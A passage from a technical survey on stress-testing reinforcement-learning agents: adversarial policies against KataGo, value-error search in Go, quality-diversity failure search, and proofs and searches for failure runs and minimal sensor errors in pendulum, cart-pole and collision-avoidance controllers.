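The defenses did make attacks harder, as the 4% in the table shows, and they worked well against any fixed adversary. After KataGo trained on ring positions, it stopped losing to the original adversary, but new versions of the attack beat it again. Testing a policy against old attacks is therefore a poor way to predict how it will do against an opponent that keeps learning.

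KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. But the vision transformer lost too, so convolution isn't the only possible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an agent that plays only copies of itself may never learn to exploit the weakness or guard against it.

### Searching for errors instead of low values

We can search for states where the predicted value and the result differ in either direction. This requires playing the game out from each candidate state, because the integer programs in earlier sections encode the network but not the moves that follow.

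Tsai and colleagues do this when they choose starting positions for training. They can measure the error directly only for positions in finished games, but the agent's tree search also visits many positions that never occur in play. They therefore train an extra network to rank positions by their likely error. Ranking works better than predicting the error because most positions have almost no error. In nine-by-nine Go, the positions stored for practice had an average error of 0.655 when added and 0.296 when removed, so practice helped the agent evaluate them.

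But these games are still self-play, so the search won't find that error if neither side builds a vulnerable ring. Training an opponent to win, by contrast, rewards it for finding the error.

Finding the mistake within a lost game is also hard. *FAR* looks for a sharp drop in predicted value and treats the actions around it as the likely cause. With KataGo's value output, this method would single out a move made just before the capture, although the real mistake came earlier. *FAR* partly prevents such errors by learning values mainly from actions that appear in its training data.

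Training an adversary takes a lot of compute, and each one tends to learn only one way to beat the policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative called MADRID, which searches for situations where a multi-agent policy fails, without using gradients or training an opponent. It uses quality-diversity search, a kind of evolutionary search that keeps the best example of each of many types, so it can return a range of failures.

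### Testing whole episodes

For a controller, a tester can skip the value network and measure what happens over a full run. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard did this by looking for persistent solutions, which are runs that never come within a chosen distance of the target state.

One of their tasks is to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. The reward at each step is zero or less, and the largest penalty is for the squared angle from upright. They compared a deep network, a network with ten neurons and several short formulas. They used an evolutionary search over starting states to find the run with the largest total penalty.

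They also changed the simulator, which moves the pendulum forward in small time steps. The controllers trained with one updating rule, and the test sometimes used another, called explicit Euler:

| Controller | Average return, training simulator | Average return, explicit Euler | Worst run found, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −927 |
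| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 | −874 |

The averages cover 100 episodes that normally last 200 steps, while the worst runs lasted 1,000, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Still, the formula looks as good as the deep network on average in the training simulator but does far worse when the simulator changes.

One of the formulas that Cyranka and colleagues derived themselves scored even lower in its worst run, at −9,869.6. That is −π² per step, the reward for a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving. The worst run the search found for the deep network totaled −426, so a better controller could probably have avoided most of the formula's penalty.

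A simulated run could be an artifact of rounding, so Cyranka and colleagues also proved that many of these runs exist. They looked near each run for a periodic orbit, which returns exactly to an earlier state and then repeats forever, so an agent on it never reaches the target. They then used a calculation with guaranteed error limits to show that a true orbit lies close to the approximate one. They proved that such orbits exist for the formula from earlier work under explicit Euler at the original time step. For one of their own formulas, an orbit exists even in the training simulator.

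Most of the proofs of bad runs concern formulas and small networks. Cyranka and colleagues proved that a deep network for a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, also has periodic orbits. These orbits can be little more than a slight wobble around the target, so a persistent solution is not always a serious failure.

The deep network did fail badly in one search on that task. With the time step halved, it averaged 761 over 100 episodes (standard deviation 18). But the search found a 2,000-step run that scored −396,075 on a measure that also penalizes speed. The pole's angle accounts for at most −2,000 of that, so nearly all of the penalty came from the speed of the cart and pole.

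Random tests miss such runs if the bad starting states are rare. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how rare they can be with a tool that splits the input space into boxes small enough to prove safe or unsafe. The total size of the unsafe boxes gives the fraction of inputs that break a safety rule. They trained thousands of agents on two navigation tasks and found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit. These regions also moved unpredictably during training, so the regions found for one version of a network may not be unsafe in the next.

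The fraction describes single decisions. An unsafe choice in a state may do no harm if the agent never reaches that state or can recover afterward, so the tester still has to run the episode to the end.

### The smallest sensor error that causes a failure

A controller that is safe when it receives the true state may fail when its sensors are slightly wrong. A tree search can find the smallest sensor error that leads from a given starting state to an unsafe one. Each branch of the tree is an action, and a verifier of the kind used for exact search finds the smallest change to the observation that makes the network choose that action. The error required for a path is the largest change required at any step, so a path with changes of 0.4%, 0% and 0.2% requires an error of 0.4%.

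The search always extends the path that requires the least sensor error. When it first reaches an unsafe state, every other path requires at least as much error, so it has found the true minimum, up to the verifier's precision and a limit on the number of steps. If that minimum is zero, the controller fails even with perfect sensors, so the fault is in the policy itself.

For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the smallest harmful error within 15 steps was 1.6% of each input's range. Two heuristic attacks first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%, so a tester who relied on them would have thought the controller about eight times as robust as it was. A trained attacker succeeded at 1.65%.

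The guarantee covers one starting state at a time, so to find the most vulnerable one, the tester has to run the search from many states, usually chosen by sampling. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, searching backward in time from a grid of collision states found a minimum of 0.63%. A method that used earlier results to choose which states to try next often missed that state and returned a different one, at 0.65%.
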